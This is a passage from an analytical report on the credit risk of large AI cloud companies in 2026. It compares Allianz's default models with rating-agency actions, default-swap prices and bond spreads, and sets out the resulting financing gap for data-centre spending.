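The example company behaves the same way. Cutting the interest rate from 4 to 2 percent lowers its distance to default by only about 0.15, slightly more than a 10 percent fall in its shares does. Extending the debt's maturity from five years to ten lowers the distance from 4.4 to 3.1, because the value of the assets has more time to change. That is a reason to worry more about a company's ten-year bonds than its five-year ones. The choice of horizon therefore also matters for leases, which can run for 15 years or more.

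The comparison with 2022 has limits. SpaceX had no listed shares then, so the models had no market price or share volatility to use for one of the panel's riskiest companies. None of the other seven defaulted, even though Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value, so it would have been wrong to read the models' results as a forecast of default. The episode is more useful as a warning about bond prices, because it suggests that a volatile stock market can make these companies look much riskier without any new borrowing. They now have much more debt, so they would enter a repeat of 2022 in a weaker position.

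## Checking the result against the rating agencies

Allianz's models rate Meta, Oracle and SpaceX below their agency ratings even before adding the off-balance-sheet commitments. The agencies have known about those commitments for months, and their analysts usually see company information that the public doesn't, as Nangle (2026) points out in *Are credit rating agencies getting fed up with hyperscalers?* Either the agencies are slow to act on what they know, or the models give too much weight to volatile share prices.

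### Current ratings and the changes in 2026

The table covers the six companies that S&P reviews as hyperscalers, so it excludes Apple and Nvidia. The months show when each rating or outlook was last reported, so older entries may have changed since. An outlook is the agency's view of which way a rating is likely to move over the next year or two.

| Company | Moody's | S&P |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Aaa, stable (February) | AAA (September) |
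| Alphabet | Aa2 (July), stable (February) | AA+ (September) |
| Amazon | A1 (July), positive (February) | AA (September) |
| Meta | Aa3 (July), stable (February) | AA- (July), negative (October) |
| SpaceX | Baa1 (July), stable (June) | BBB, stable (June) |
| Oracle | Baa2, negative (November) | BBB-, stable (September) |

The main rating actions of the year were these:

- On 18 June, SpaceX received its first ratings: Baa1 from Moody's, BBB from S&P and BBB+ from Fitch, the third large agency, according to Reuters. Moody's pointed to the company's "exceptional franchise strength" in rocket launches and satellite internet, Euronews (2026) reported.
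- On 9 July, S&P cut Oracle from BBB to BBB- and changed its outlook from negative to stable. It said it had underestimated how much Oracle would have to invest in AI.
- On 30 October, S&P changed Meta's outlook from stable to negative.
- On 2 November, Moody's and Fitch both left Oracle's rating where it was, as the company raised another $20 billion.

Sources conflict on two of these entries. 董's *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”* dates the Oracle cut to 12 July, but PPC Land and other reports give 9 July. GlobalCapital lists SpaceX as BBB+ at S&P and BBB at Fitch, but appears to have swapped the two ratings.

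The agencies often disagree. S&P rates Alphabet one notch higher than Moody's does and Amazon two notches higher, but it rates Oracle and SpaceX one notch lower. If Allianz's "1-2 notches" meant steps on the full scale rather than letter grades, the commitments would affect ratings no more than the choice of agency does.

### How an agency reaches a rating

A rating agency's analysts forecast a company's business and finances several years ahead, and a committee then decides the rating. PPC Land's account of Oracle's rating cut shows what goes into that decision.

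S&P considered the strength of Oracle's business. Oracle made its name in business software, which brings in steady revenue because customers rarely switch. Cloud infrastructure supplied 27 percent of Oracle's revenue in fiscal 2026 (the year to May), and S&P expects that share to reach almost 60 percent by fiscal 2028. Oracle has to spend heavily on cloud infrastructure up front and earns the money back only over contracts lasting several years. S&P called cloud infrastructure a "no moat business", meaning one with no lasting advantage over competitors, according to Koharki (2026) in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*.

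S&P had expected Oracle's capital expenditure to be $60 billion in fiscal 2027, but Oracle's guidance was $90 billion to $95 billion. S&P now expects the company to spend nearly $42 billion more than it brings in that year, up from $24 billion in the earlier forecast. The new figure already includes money that customers pay in advance.

Rating agencies also compare a company's debt with its EBITDA, a rough measure of a year's operating cash earnings. A ratio of 4 means the company would need four years of those earnings to repay all its debt. S&P's limit for Oracle's old BBB rating was 4, and the agency forecast a ratio in the mid-4s for fiscal 2027.

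S&P acted after changing its view of the business and of how much cash it would use. The ratio doesn't explain the timing, because S&P's previous forecast was worse, at 4.8, and planned share sales had since improved the figure.

The committee must also judge what managers will do. S&P believes Oracle is firmly committed to staying investment grade. In February Oracle issued $5 billion of preferred stock that must later convert into ordinary shares, and it planned to sell another $20 billion of equity during 2026. S&P expects Oracle to sell more equity if its finances weaken.

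A model that uses share prices has no input for such promises, but it reacts much faster. Oracle's share price halved between June and early August, according to Ranganathan in *Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy*. GlobalCapital put the value of Oracle's shares at $361 billion in July, so they had been worth roughly $720 billion before the fall. The calculation here uses a 4 percent interest rate and makes two simplifying assumptions, that Oracle's $129.5 billion of debt falls due in five years and that its asset volatility is 40 percent. Merton's model then gives a five-year default probability of about 3 percent before the fall and 11 percent after it. Moody's, by contrast, rated Oracle Baa2 in February, July and November.

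### S&P's September review

S&P's outlook for the hyperscalers, dated 3 September 2026 according to EconoTimes, gives each company a limit for adjusted debt as a multiple of EBITDA. S&P might lower a company's rating if its debt exceeds that limit. Nangle reports limits of about 1 for Microsoft and 4.5 for Oracle.

Microsoft has the tighter limit because it is rated AAA, and a company must have very little debt to keep that rating. A company rated BBB- can have much more debt before it becomes junk. Microsoft could pass its limit and still be one of the safest corporate borrowers in the world. The limits therefore measure how close a company is to losing its current rating, not how close it is to default.

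Amazon is on course to pass its limit by 2027 unless its earnings grow faster or its spending slows. Nangle cautions that a downgrade wouldn't be automatic, since the committee could find good reasons to wait. He also thinks a move from AA to the top of the A range would do little harm. Moody's already rates Amazon at that level, and in February it was considering an upgrade. The two agencies' ratings may end up closer together without either agency finding much wrong with Amazon's credit.

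Alphabet has far more room within its AA+ rating. In July, FactSet (2026) judged that every hyperscaler except Oracle had substantial headroom before a downgrade. That judgment now looks too optimistic about Amazon.

All of this depends on EBITDA forecasts, and S&P Global Ratings has little to base them on. The six companies don't quantify their returns on AI investment, even though those returns are critical to the ratings. S&P suggests that the returns may be difficult to calculate, or that the companies may prefer not to share them. S&P therefore assumes that the investment will succeed, and its models generally have revenue accelerating in 2028 while capital expenditure grows more slowly.

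That assumption is defensible, since these companies have made very profitable investments before and customers have signed contracts for much of the new capacity. But Nangle points out that EBITDA has to grow quickly just to keep pace with the planned debt. A company could earn more than it did last year and still miss S&P's forecast by enough to put its rating at risk.

### How much debt or lost profit would trigger a review

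Andrew Chang, S&P's analyst for Oracle, told Ranganathan that the company's ratio was 3.6 in May and would peak at 4.4 within two years. S&P could cut Oracle's rating again if the ratio stayed above 4.5.

Oracle's reported debt of $129.5 billion was about 4.3 times its EBITDA, which makes EBITDA roughly $30 billion. S&P's ratio for May is lower than 4.3, probably because S&P subtracts cash from debt. Keeping EBITDA at $30 billion gives these results:

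| Starting ratio | Extra debt needed to reach 4.5 | Or lost EBITDA needed to reach 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 (May 2026) | $27 billion, or 25 percent | $6 billion, or 20 percent |
| 4.4 (forecast peak) | $3 billion, or 2.3 percent | $0.7 billion, or 2.2 percent |

For the first row, debt is 3.6 × $30 billion, or $108 billion, and the limit is 4.5 × $30 billion, or $135 billion. Debt would reach the limit if it rose by $27 billion, or if it stayed at $108 billion while EBITDA fell to $24 billion.

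EBITDA should be higher by the time the ratio peaks, so the dollar amounts in the second row are too low. If EBITDA had doubled to $60 billion, Oracle could add $6 billion of debt or lose $1.3 billion of EBITDA, but the percentages would be just as small. A data centre that opened a few months late could use up the whole margin, though S&P would have to expect the ratio to stay high before acting.

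A dollar of lost profit can do more damage than a dollar of new debt. At a debt limit of 4.5 times EBITDA, losing $1 of EBITDA uses up as much room as borrowing $4.50. At Microsoft's limit of 1, the two count equally. This helps explain why S&P's Mark Habib named disappointing profits as the main risk to the hyperscalers' ratings.

The same arithmetic shows why Oracle sells shares. On 2 November, it raised $10 billion from notes and $10 billion from new shares priced 11.2 percent below the previous Friday's close, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026). If Oracle had also borrowed and spent the second $10 billion, the ratio would have been about 0.17 higher at $60 billion of EBITDA, which alone could take a peak of 4.4 past the limit. In effect, shareholders accepted a lower price for the new shares to protect Oracle's credit rating.

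The main thing to watch at Microsoft is its leases that have not yet started, which came to $329 billion in its latest accounts. S&P would count them as about $230 billion of debt if they all ran for 15 years and it discounted them at 5 percent. Once they had all begun, Microsoft would need at least $230 billion of EBITDA to stay within the limit of debt at 1 times EBITDA, before subtracting its cash. The leases that lower Microsoft's rating in Allianz's models could therefore eventually threaten its AAA at S&P too, but passing the limit would normally lower that rating by one notch, not the four to six that the models imply.

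### Oracle, one notch above junk

On a call on 13 July, which Koharki quotes, S&P described Oracle and SpaceX as outliers among investment-grade companies and acknowledged that Oracle's financial ratios don't meet the investment-grade standard today. S&P kept Oracle's rating because it expects the company's AI contracts to produce cash in their third, fourth and fifth years.

Koharki, an accounting professor at Purdue University, thinks this is too lenient. S&P called Oracle a "show me" story with limited visibility, and he asks how a company with such an uncertain future can deserve an investment-grade rating. He also argues that S&P's forecasts are inconsistent, because they show Oracle's debt rising 412 percent between fiscal 2022 and 2028 but its interest costs rising only 271 percent. Interest would therefore fall by more than a quarter as a share of debt, which Koharki says can happen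 only if Oracle's borrowing gets much cheaper.

The word "only" is too strong. A company that borrows heavily late in the year pays just a few months' interest on that debt that year, which could explain part of the difference. But Oracle's borrowing isn't getting cheaper. The notes it sold in November pay between 7 and 8.65 percent.

Oracle also leases data centres for 15 to 19 years while its customers sign for up to five, a mismatch that Chang called an "absolutely key risk". Even if every current customer, including OpenAI, pays in full, Oracle will have to find new business for the remaining 10 to 14 years of each lease.

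Moody's is also wary. It affirmed Oracle's Baa2 rating in November but kept the negative outlook, citing the cost of the build-out, uncertain financing and Oracle's reliance on OpenAI. Eastmoney's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026) reports that Moody's thinks Oracle's AI infrastructure could cost more than $500 billion in total, including chips and leased buildings. Oracle's free cash flow fell from minus $23.7 billion in the 12 months to May to minus $35 billion in the 12 months to August, so the deficit was widening quickly towards S&P's forecast of $42 billion.

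Fitch makes the best case for patience with Oracle. Eastmoney's *惠誉确认甲骨文“BBB”发行人评级* (2026) reports that Fitch expects the company's free cash flow to turn clearly positive in fiscal 2029, as customers start paying for capacity and capital expenditure falls. Oracle has more than $37 billion of cash and securities, in addition to the $20 billion it raised in November. Only about $10 billion of its debt falls due in fiscal 2028, and its last bonds mature in 2066. Oracle is therefore unlikely to run out of money soon, even if its ratios look poor.

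Fitch had also said in February that it might act if debt stayed above 3.5 times EBITDA, or above 4 times with rents included. Moody's puts the adjusted ratio above 4. Fitch still affirmed the rating with a stable outlook, presumably because it expects the ratio to fall. The published limits leave the agencies a lot of discretion.

S&P has set itself three tests for another cut. It could act if Oracle's ratio stays above 4.5, if it stops believing that free operating cash flow will turn positive by fiscal 2029, or if it loses faith in Oracle's AI strategy or the AI industry generally. (Koharki gives the cash-flow deadline as 2028, but 2029 fits S&P's other forecasts.)

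### Forced selling

Oracle's rating matters to many investors who never chose to buy its bonds, because anyone with a fund that tracks Bloomberg's main index of US investment-grade corporate bonds probably owns some. Oracle has $117 billion of bonds in the index, more than any other non-financial company except Amazon, according to The Next Web's *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*.

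Investors call a company that drops from investment grade to junk a fallen angel. A pension fund whose rules allow only investment-grade bonds would have to sell Oracle's bonds after a downgrade to junk, even if its managers were confident that Oracle would repay them in full. An index fund would sell once its index dropped the bonds. Many of these funds would sell at about the same time, mostly to junk-bond funds and hedge funds, which could wait for a low price.

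If Oracle's spread widened by one percentage point, $117 billion of ten-year bonds would lose about $8 billion in value. Part of that loss would come before the downgrade, because investors who expected it would have sold earlier. According to Ranganathan, Oracle's bonds already yielded as much as typical junk bonds in August.

One more cut by S&P alone would not remove Oracle from the index, because Bloomberg uses the middle of the three agencies' ratings, and Moody's and Fitch both rate Oracle two notches above junk. One of them would also have to cut by two notches. Some funds have stricter rules and would sell after the first downgrade to junk, but the worst of the forced selling would come only if a second agency also downgraded Oracle to junk. In late July, Lindsay Tyler of Morgan Stanley warned that a second agency might move Oracle to the lowest investment-grade level by the end of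 the year. Neither Moody's nor Fitch had done so when they reviewed the company in November.

A downgrade would also cost Oracle money directly. The interest rate on its $10 billion credit line and the funding of large projects, such as a Michigan data-centre campus with $14 billion of debt, both depend on its rating. Oracle has warned investors that a downgrade could affect the terms of its data-centre leases. Higher costs would reduce its cash flow and make a further downgrade more likely. None of Allianz's three models includes this feedback.

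### Debt that S&P cannot see

Agencies can adjust only for commitments they know about. Habib warned about unseen debt at a roundtable in London on 19 October. He described cases in which a hyperscaler in effect guarantees a large data-centre project or supports a smaller AI company. Some of the resulting obligations may not appear in the hyperscaler's disclosures or in the deals S&P rates, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026).

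Habib named no companies. The unseen debt matters more for companies with less headroom. An unknown $5 billion guarantee would not change Alphabet's rating, but it would use up most or all of Oracle's headroom at the forecast peak if S&P counted it in full.

Habib was also asked whether a sell-off in AI-related bonds meant investors saw risks the ratings had missed. He said S&P saw no major disconnect that required a change in ratings. The two statements are compatible if the unseen debts are small or belong mainly to companies with plenty of room for more debt. But S&P can't be sure of that, because it has no estimate of the unseen debts' size.

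### Slow agencies or overreacting models?

Oracle is the best evidence that agencies are slow. S&P gave it a negative outlook in July 2025 and took a year to cut the rating, by one notch. S&P said on the July call that it was routinely "playing catch up" with the rise in capital expenditure. Allianz's models probably rate Oracle as junk on its existing debt alone, and S&P agrees that Oracle's current ratios are at junk level. Allianz and S&P disagree about how much weight to give cash that Oracle hasn't earned yet.

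The agencies also have a reason to be lenient, because the companies they rate pay them, as Moody's discloses in its reports. A hyperscaler that sells tens of billions of dollars of bonds a year is a valuable customer. But nothing suggests that fees influenced these ratings, and S&P cut Oracle's rating just as the company was preparing to raise more money.

Meta is the best evidence that the models overstate credit risk. On recognised debt alone, Allianz's models rate it Baa, at least four notches below its Aa3 from Moody's. Yet in July Meta had more cash than debt, and Ranganathan puts its debt below one year's EBITDA. It is hard to see why such a company should be rated only one letter grade above junk. Most of the group still looks in good shape when leases are counted. *AI Credit* (2026), by the smaller rating agency KBRA, found that six of seven large AI companies, almost certainly all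 but Oracle, had lease-adjusted debt below 1.5 times EBITDA, even though the seven had $3.2 trillion of commitments.

Including the commitments widens the gap between Meta's rating in Allianz's models and its rating from Moody's to at least seven notches. The agencies may close some of that gap by downgrading Meta, because its leases and contracts nearly doubled between March and September. S&P has already changed its outlook on Meta to negative, but when a negative outlook leads to a downgrade, it is usually by one notch.

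The models' estimate for SpaceX and Moody's rating of it both rest on limited evidence. The models used 12 days of share prices, while Moody's was rating a company with a short public record and negative free cash flow. Advisor Perspectives (2026) notes that Moody's first rating of Nvidia, almost a decade ago, was also Baa1, when Nvidia had little debt, more than $1 billion of free cash flow and 16 years as a public company.

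For Microsoft and Alphabet, the models and the agencies broadly agree when the models count only recognised debt. This agreement offers limited reassurance because both methods depend on AI being profitable. S&P includes AI profits in its EBITDA forecasts, and the models use share prices, which are high partly because investors expect large profits from AI. If those profits didn't arrive, the model ratings would fall within days and the agencies' ratings would follow over months.

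## Checking the result against bond and swap prices

Investors who trade bonds and default swaps price the same risk that Allianz and the agencies estimate, and they lose money if they get it wrong. Allianz found that the average price of five-year default swaps on the companies in its panel rose from about 22 to about 50 basis points in a year. It concluded that investors had recognised that the risk was growing but not its full size. Swap prices have risen much further since the study came out in September, most of all for Oracle and SpaceX.

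### Swap prices up to December 2026

Insuring Oracle's debt for five years cost a record 385 basis points on 4 December, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*. Oracle's shares fell 7.8 percent the same day, after reports that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20 percent. S&P Global's *What Do Credit Default Swaps in the Technology Sector Signal* (2026) gives a late-February price of about 164 basis points for an unnamed "Company A", which appears to be Oracle based on the description of its debts and contracts.

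The table compares MUFG's prices for 17 July with later ones. The latest SpaceX price comes from Duprey's *The Cost of Insuring SpaceX and Oracle Against Default Just Hit Record* (2026), and those for Meta and Nvidia come from Hedgeweek's *AI debt concerns fuel surge in credit default swap trading*. Prices for Alphabet and Amazon also reached records in October, though they were far below Oracle's, according to KSL's *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles*.

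| Five-year CDS, basis points | 17 July 2026 | Latest price |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 48 | |
| Alphabet | 57 | Record (October) |
| Amazon | 57 | Record (October) |
| Meta | 76 | 108 (October) |
| Nvidia | | 101 (October) |
| SpaceX | 158 | 296 (25 November) |
| Oracle | 189 | 385 (4 December) |
| Index of investment-grade companies | 51 | |
| Index of junk-rated companies | 306 | |

Bond investors ranked the companies similarly. In mid-July, Oracle's 2036 bond had a spread of 205 basis points, according to 财联社's *AI信贷市场已现“恐慌迹象”？甲骨文五年期CDS创下历史新高* (2026), and SpaceX's ten-year bond had a spread of 192. MUFG put the average spread at 76 for all investment-grade companies and 83 for those in technology.

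Oracle's swap price has risen unevenly. 赵 reports in *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高* that it closed at 198.18 basis points on 27 March and 198.23 on 17 July, using figures from a different data provider than MUFG's. S&P downgraded Oracle between those dates, but the July price was almost exactly the same as the March peak. The price then nearly doubled in less than five months.

Allianz's average of 50 basis points is hard to reproduce from these prices. The six available July prices add up to 585 basis points. Even if insuring Apple and Nvidia had cost nothing, the average for all eight companies would have been 73. Allianz may have left out Oracle or SpaceX, or given the largest companies more weight.

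The starting figure of 22 is doubtful too. IFR's *Taking a position* (2025) reports that no real market in Meta swaps existed until late October 2025, when the company announced a $30 billion bond sale. Trading in Nvidia swaps rose sharply in mid-November. In early December, contracts on Nvidia covered $35 million of debt, compared with $14.1 billion for Oracle. Part of the increase from 22 to 50 may therefore have occurred because real trading began in contracts that hardly anyone had priced before.

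The simple average of the latest prices for the seven companies in the table is about 150 basis points, using July's figures where there is nothing newer. Oracle and SpaceX account for nearly two-thirds of the total. The other five average about 74, so most of the increase since the summer, but not all of it, came from the two weakest borrowers.

### From a price to a chance of default

Suppose a swap costs 50 basis points a year and bondholders would recover 40 percent of their money in a default. The seller of the swap collects 0.5 percent a year and pays out 60 percent if the company defaults. To break even, the seller needs a yearly default probability of no more than:

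0.5 percent ÷ 0.60 = 0.83 percent

Over five years, that comes to about 4 percent. The same formula gives five-year probabilities of roughly 9 percent for Meta, 22 percent for SpaceX and 27 percent for Oracle at their latest prices. According to IFR, the market implied 5 percent for Meta and 10 percent for Oracle a year ago. For CoreWeave, whose swaps cost 1,314 basis points in late November, the formula gives 67 percent, close to the 68 percent that Duprey reports.

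These break-even figures overstate how often investors expect companies to default. The investment-grade index in the table has an average rating of about A-, and its price of 51 basis points implies that 0.85 percent of such companies default each year. On the scale in Vasicek's slides, A-rated companies default at a rate of 0.10 percent, which would justify a price of about 6 basis points. The other 45 basis points compensate the seller for the risk that defaults will come in a recession, as they tend to, when losses hurt most. They also compensate the seller because the swap can lose value long before it expires, and getting out of it early may be expensive.

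The *Global Debt Report 2026* from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reaches a different conclusion. It finds that corporate bonds have become easier to trade and that investors have become more willing to take risks. Both changes have shrunk the extra compensation investors receive for risks other than expected default losses, and the report concludes that spreads now mainly cover those losses. That is hard to reconcile with the historical default rates of safe companies, unless investors expect many more defaults than in the past. But if compensation for other risks is already low across the bond market, hyperscaler bondholders have less of it to offset bad news about AI.

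### How much the hyperscalers have borrowed

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $20 billion of bonds in 2024 and $109 billion in 2025, about $90 billion of that in the last four months. By mid-May 2026 they had sold another $152 billion, according to *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk* (Eufinger and Sakasai, 2026), which cites an expected total of about $300 billion for the year. PIMCO counts only new bonds that qualify for the main indices and gets $136 billion for part of 2026.

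Later totals cover more than bonds. Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026) reports that the five had raised nearly $302 billion by 22 July, including share sales. Goldman Sachs' total, which also counts loans and other AI-related companies, had reached $489 billion by then, compared with $322 billion for all of 2025. Hedgeweek's figure for AI-related borrowing was lower even in October, at $466 billion, so it must be using a narrower definition.

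These are some of the largest deals:

- Oracle raised $30 billion in February 2026, which probably includes its $5 billion of preferred stock, and sold $10 billion of notes in November.
- SpaceX sold $25 billion of bonds in June.
- Alphabet raised $25 billion in November 2025 and sold a 100-year bond in February 2026, the first from a technology company in decades.
- Amazon made the largest corporate bond sale on record.
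- Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, for which investors placed orders worth $125 billion.

Eufinger and Sakasai estimate that AI-related debt makes up about 15 percent of the US investment-grade market. Bonds from the five hyperscalers alone could exceed 5 percent of the index by the end of 2026. As that share grows, funds that track the index have to buy more of these bonds, regardless of their managers' views on AI.

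With 5 percent of its holdings in hyperscaler bonds, such a fund would still face only a small direct risk. If those bonds lost 3.5 percent of their value and nothing else changed, the fund would lose less than 0.2 percent. A general fall in technology bonds would do more damage, because the whole sector could reach about 17 percent of the index within two years.

### What wider spreads cost a bondholder

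Duration measures how sensitive a bond's price is to its yield. A bond with a duration of seven years loses about 7 percent of its value when its yield rises by one percentage point. If spreads widen by 50 basis points and Treasury yields stay the same, that bond loses about 3.5 percent, and a bond with a duration of 15 years loses about 7.5 percent.

Long bonds make up a large part of the hyperscalers' borrowing. For instance, Meta's 30-year bonds from October 2025 paid 98 basis points more than Treasury bonds when issued. If that spread widened by 50 basis points, bondholders would lose the equivalent of more than seven years of the extra interest.

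SpaceX's bonds show how quickly such losses can occur. The company priced $25 billion of bonds in five maturities on 23 June 2026, 11 days after listing its shares. Spreads on all five had widened by 17 July, when MUFG published the figures below. The price losses assume that each bond initially yielded 6 percent and that Treasury yields did not change.

| SpaceX bond | Spread at sale, basis points | Spread on 17 July | Loss in price | Years of spread needed to make up the loss |
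|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-year | 110 | 142 | 1.4 percent | 1.2 |
| 7-year | 130 | 170 | 2.2 percent | 1.7 |
| 10-year | 140 | 192 | 3.8 percent | 2.7 |
| 20-year | 165 | 234 | 7.5 percent | 4.6 |
| 30-year | 175 | 238 | 8.2 percent | 4.7 |

MUFG attributes the weak trading to the difficulty of building rockets, satellites and AI infrastructure at the same time, and to SpaceX's negative free cash flow and heavy spending. Buyers of the longest bonds lost the most, partly because those bonds' spreads widened more and partly because a given change in spread has a larger effect on the price of a longer bond. Allianz had noted the same pattern across technology bonds and warned that the pressure could reach shorter maturities. It did for SpaceX, whose five-year default insurance rose in price from 158 basis points in July to 226 in October and 296 in late November.

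Investors seem to be charging for what SpaceX will borrow later, because its existing debts can't explain a price that high. In its first quarter as a public company, SpaceX reported $93.5 billion of cash and $65.5 billion of total liabilities, according to Duprey. It could have paid everyone it owed and had $28 billion left. But it also spent $18.4 billion on long-lived assets that quarter, and at that rate the cash would last about five quarters without money from the rest of the business. A model based on SpaceX's current balance sheet would leave out the borrowing still to come.

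### Weaker credit, too many bonds, or hedging?

Spreads can widen for reasons largely unrelated to whether a company will repay. BIS researchers attributed the earlier rise in hyperscaler swap prices to the volume of new debt and uncertainty about whether the projects would pay off.

New bonds tend to lower prices because investors limit how much they lend to any one company. Suppose a $10 billion fund may lend at most 2 percent of its money to a single borrower. Once it owns $200 million of Oracle's bonds, it can't buy more, even if its managers think Oracle is safe. Oracle must then offer a higher yield to attract other buyers. MUFG adds that some investors sell older technology bonds to buy new ones at a discount, which lowers the price of the old bonds too.

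The supply of bonds has not made borrowing more expensive for everyone, though. In November 2025, when the average investment-grade spread had risen from about 70 to 85 basis points, an analyst told Fortune (2025) that it could reach 95 if the hyperscalers kept borrowing. The hyperscalers went on to borrow far more than before, but MUFG put the average spread at 76 in July. Investors were charging technology companies in particular more to borrow.

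Hedging affects swaps more directly. A bank that has lent heavily to a data-centre project may buy swaps on the tenant to reduce its exposure. Andrew Weinberg, a portfolio manager at the hedge fund Saba Capital Management, calls many of these buyers "captive" (Treasury & Risk, 2026). They include bank lending desks, which may have to buy protection even when they think it costs too much. Stock investors also buy swaps as a cheaper way to insure against a fall in technology shares, according to Hedgeweek. Weekly trading in swaps on seven companies, including Oracle, SpaceX and Meta, rose from less than $2 billion in July to more than $9 billion in September.

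Comparing a bond with a swap of the same length helps to separate these causes. Heavy bond issuance should mainly widen the bond's spread, while heavy hedging should mainly raise the swap's price. If the company's credit has weakened, both should rise by about the same amount. Between the sale and 17 July, the spread on SpaceX's five-year bond widened by 32 basis points and the price of its five-year swap rose by 48. Hedging probably explains much of the 16-point difference. Weaker credit or oversupply must explain the rest of the increases, but this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

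Oracle's bond and swap spreads were closer together in December. Its 2031 bonds yielded 8.47 percent on the day its swap reached 385 basis points. If Treasury yields were still near the 4.8 percent of early September, the bond's spread was about 370 basis points. A shortage of swap sellers can't by itself explain why bond buyers demanded nearly as high a spread. The swap price also jumped on bad news about OpenAI, and worries about Oracle's credit explain that better than the supply of bonds does.

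### Has the market underestimated the risk?

Allianz bases its claim on ratios. Swap prices roughly doubled, while the average spread in its models rose sixfold. The comparison looks very different in basis points if the model spread rose from about 2 to about 12, as estimated earlier.

| | Before | After | Ratio | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market price of default insurance | 22 | 50 | 2.3 | 28 |
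| Average spread in Allianz's models | About 2 | About 12 | 6 | About 10 |

In basis points, the market price rose almost three times as much as the model spread and ended about four times as high. The model's ratio is large only because its spread started close to zero. To match that ratio, the average swap price would have had to rise by 110 basis points, from 22 to 132, while the commitments add only 10 in the models.

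Allianz could reply that the levels are not comparable, because structural models usually underestimate spreads for safe companies. Even if expected losses rise sixfold, spreads may rise by less, because some of what investors charge, such as the cost of trading, doesn't grow in proportion to default risk. The market's ratio also measures a change over a year, while the model's measures the effect of adding commitments, some of which investors already knew about at the start of that year.

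Ratings offer a fairer comparison. In July, insuring the debt of Microsoft, which S&P rates AAA, cost 48 basis points, and insuring the investment-grade index, which has an average rating of A-, cost 51. Investors were therefore treating Microsoft roughly like an A- company. Allianz's models rate it A after adding the commitments, so swap prices already reflected the full downgrade that the study calculates.

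Meta is a similar case. In February, S&P Global put the average price for Oracle's BBB-rated peers at 68 basis points and the gap between BBB and BB technology companies at about 65, which suggests a price of roughly 133 for a BB company. Meta's price rose from 76 in July to 108 in October, moving from near the BBB average to more than halfway towards the BB estimate. The benchmarks may have risen since February, which would make Meta look somewhat better. Allianz's models rate it Ba, equivalent to BB. Swap prices for Oracle and SpaceX implied ratings far below investment grade in November, according to an IFR report that Duprey cites.

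Central bankers have noticed the gap between prices and agency ratings. In November, the European Central Bank observed that spreads on hyperscaler bonds had widened relative to those on other corporate bonds. Lichtenberg lists ratings "the bond market may not believe" among the parallels the bank drew with 2008. Arise News reported that an earlier post on the ECB's blog questioned whether the companies' strong ratings fully captured the risks of their growing debt, though the post does not necessarily reflect the bank's official view.

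Oxford Law Blogs goes further, arguing that swap prices reflect information that rating methods are not designed to capture, including commitments that accounting rules only partly recognise. That may be true, but hedging also affects swap prices. A bank that buys protection on Microsoft to stay within its lending limits pushes the price up even if it knows nothing about Microsoft that S&P doesn't.

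Prices have risen sharply since September. For Meta at least, this may be partly because its leases and contracts grew by almost 30 percent between June and September, which gave investors new commitments to price as well as old ones to reconsider. The rise therefore doesn't by itself prove Allianz right about the market's complacency.

### Do the spreads pay enough?

Michael Lebowitz, the portfolio manager who wrote the *Hidden Debt* article for Advisor Perspectives, thinks the alarm is overdone. In the summer he argued that rising swap prices reflected "an Oracle problem". He calculated that debt plus off-balance-sheet commitments was more than ten times equity at Oracle, about twice equity at Meta, and about equal to equity at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. He added that bond investors read about these commitments in public filings, so spreads already include them.

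He was right that Oracle was in a different position from the rest, but the records that Meta, Nvidia, Amazon and Alphabet set in October make it harder to call this only an Oracle problem. His other argument shows that investors could have priced the commitments, but they may still have charged too little, since they can read a filing and misjudge the demand for AI.

Weinberg was calm in February because most of the large technology companies had little debt and their spreads were only slightly below the average for corporate bonds. He expected companies with strong balance sheets and trillion-dollar values to do better than other borrowers in many bad scenarios. Hedge funds, including his own, were therefore willing to sell protection on them. Other traders told Treasury & Risk that the rush of bond sales showed complacency and mispriced risk.

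PIMCO's view falls in between. It considers the strongest hyperscalers much sounder than telecoms companies were at a similar stage of the 1990s boom, but worries that lenders are relying on rates of data-centre use that nobody has yet seen on a large scale. It prefers loans backed by physical assets, which lenders can claim if the forecasts prove wrong.

The worked example with quadrupled debt gives a rough test of whether the price of Meta's credit risk is high enough. With all the debt counted, the yearly default rate was 0.6 or 1.5 percent, depending on how volatile the business was. If lenders lose 60 percent in a default, they need 36 or 90 basis points a year to cover their expected losses. July's price of 76 basis points covered the lower figure but not the higher. October's 108 covers both, but in the harsher case it leaves only 18 basis points for the risk that Meta gets into trouble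 during a wider crash. Bai and colleagues' work suggests that investors require a large premium for that kind of risk.

Allianz's case is stronger for investors who may have to sell early. An investor who sold five-year protection on $10 million of Oracle's debt on 17 July, at 189 basis points, would have collected about $72,000 by 4 December. Cancelling the contract at that day's price would have cost roughly $700,000, even though Oracle had not defaulted. If the investor can hold the contract until 2031 and Oracle keeps paying its debts, they will earn about $945,000 in total.

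## What weaker credit would mean for financing AI infrastructure

Wider spreads have already cost bondholders money, but they would slow data centre construction only if they kept companies from raising the money they still need.

### The gap between spending and cash

On 30 November 2026, Moody's forecast that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave would make capital expenditures of $800 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027, according to 东方财富网's *穆迪：美国六大云服务商明年AI支出或超1万亿美元* (2026). The six companies' cash flow after dividends was $644 billion in the year to June, $156 billion less than the 2026 forecast. If cash flow didn't grow, the gap would exceed $356 billion in 2027. Cash flow would have to rise by more than 31 percent to keep the gap from widening.

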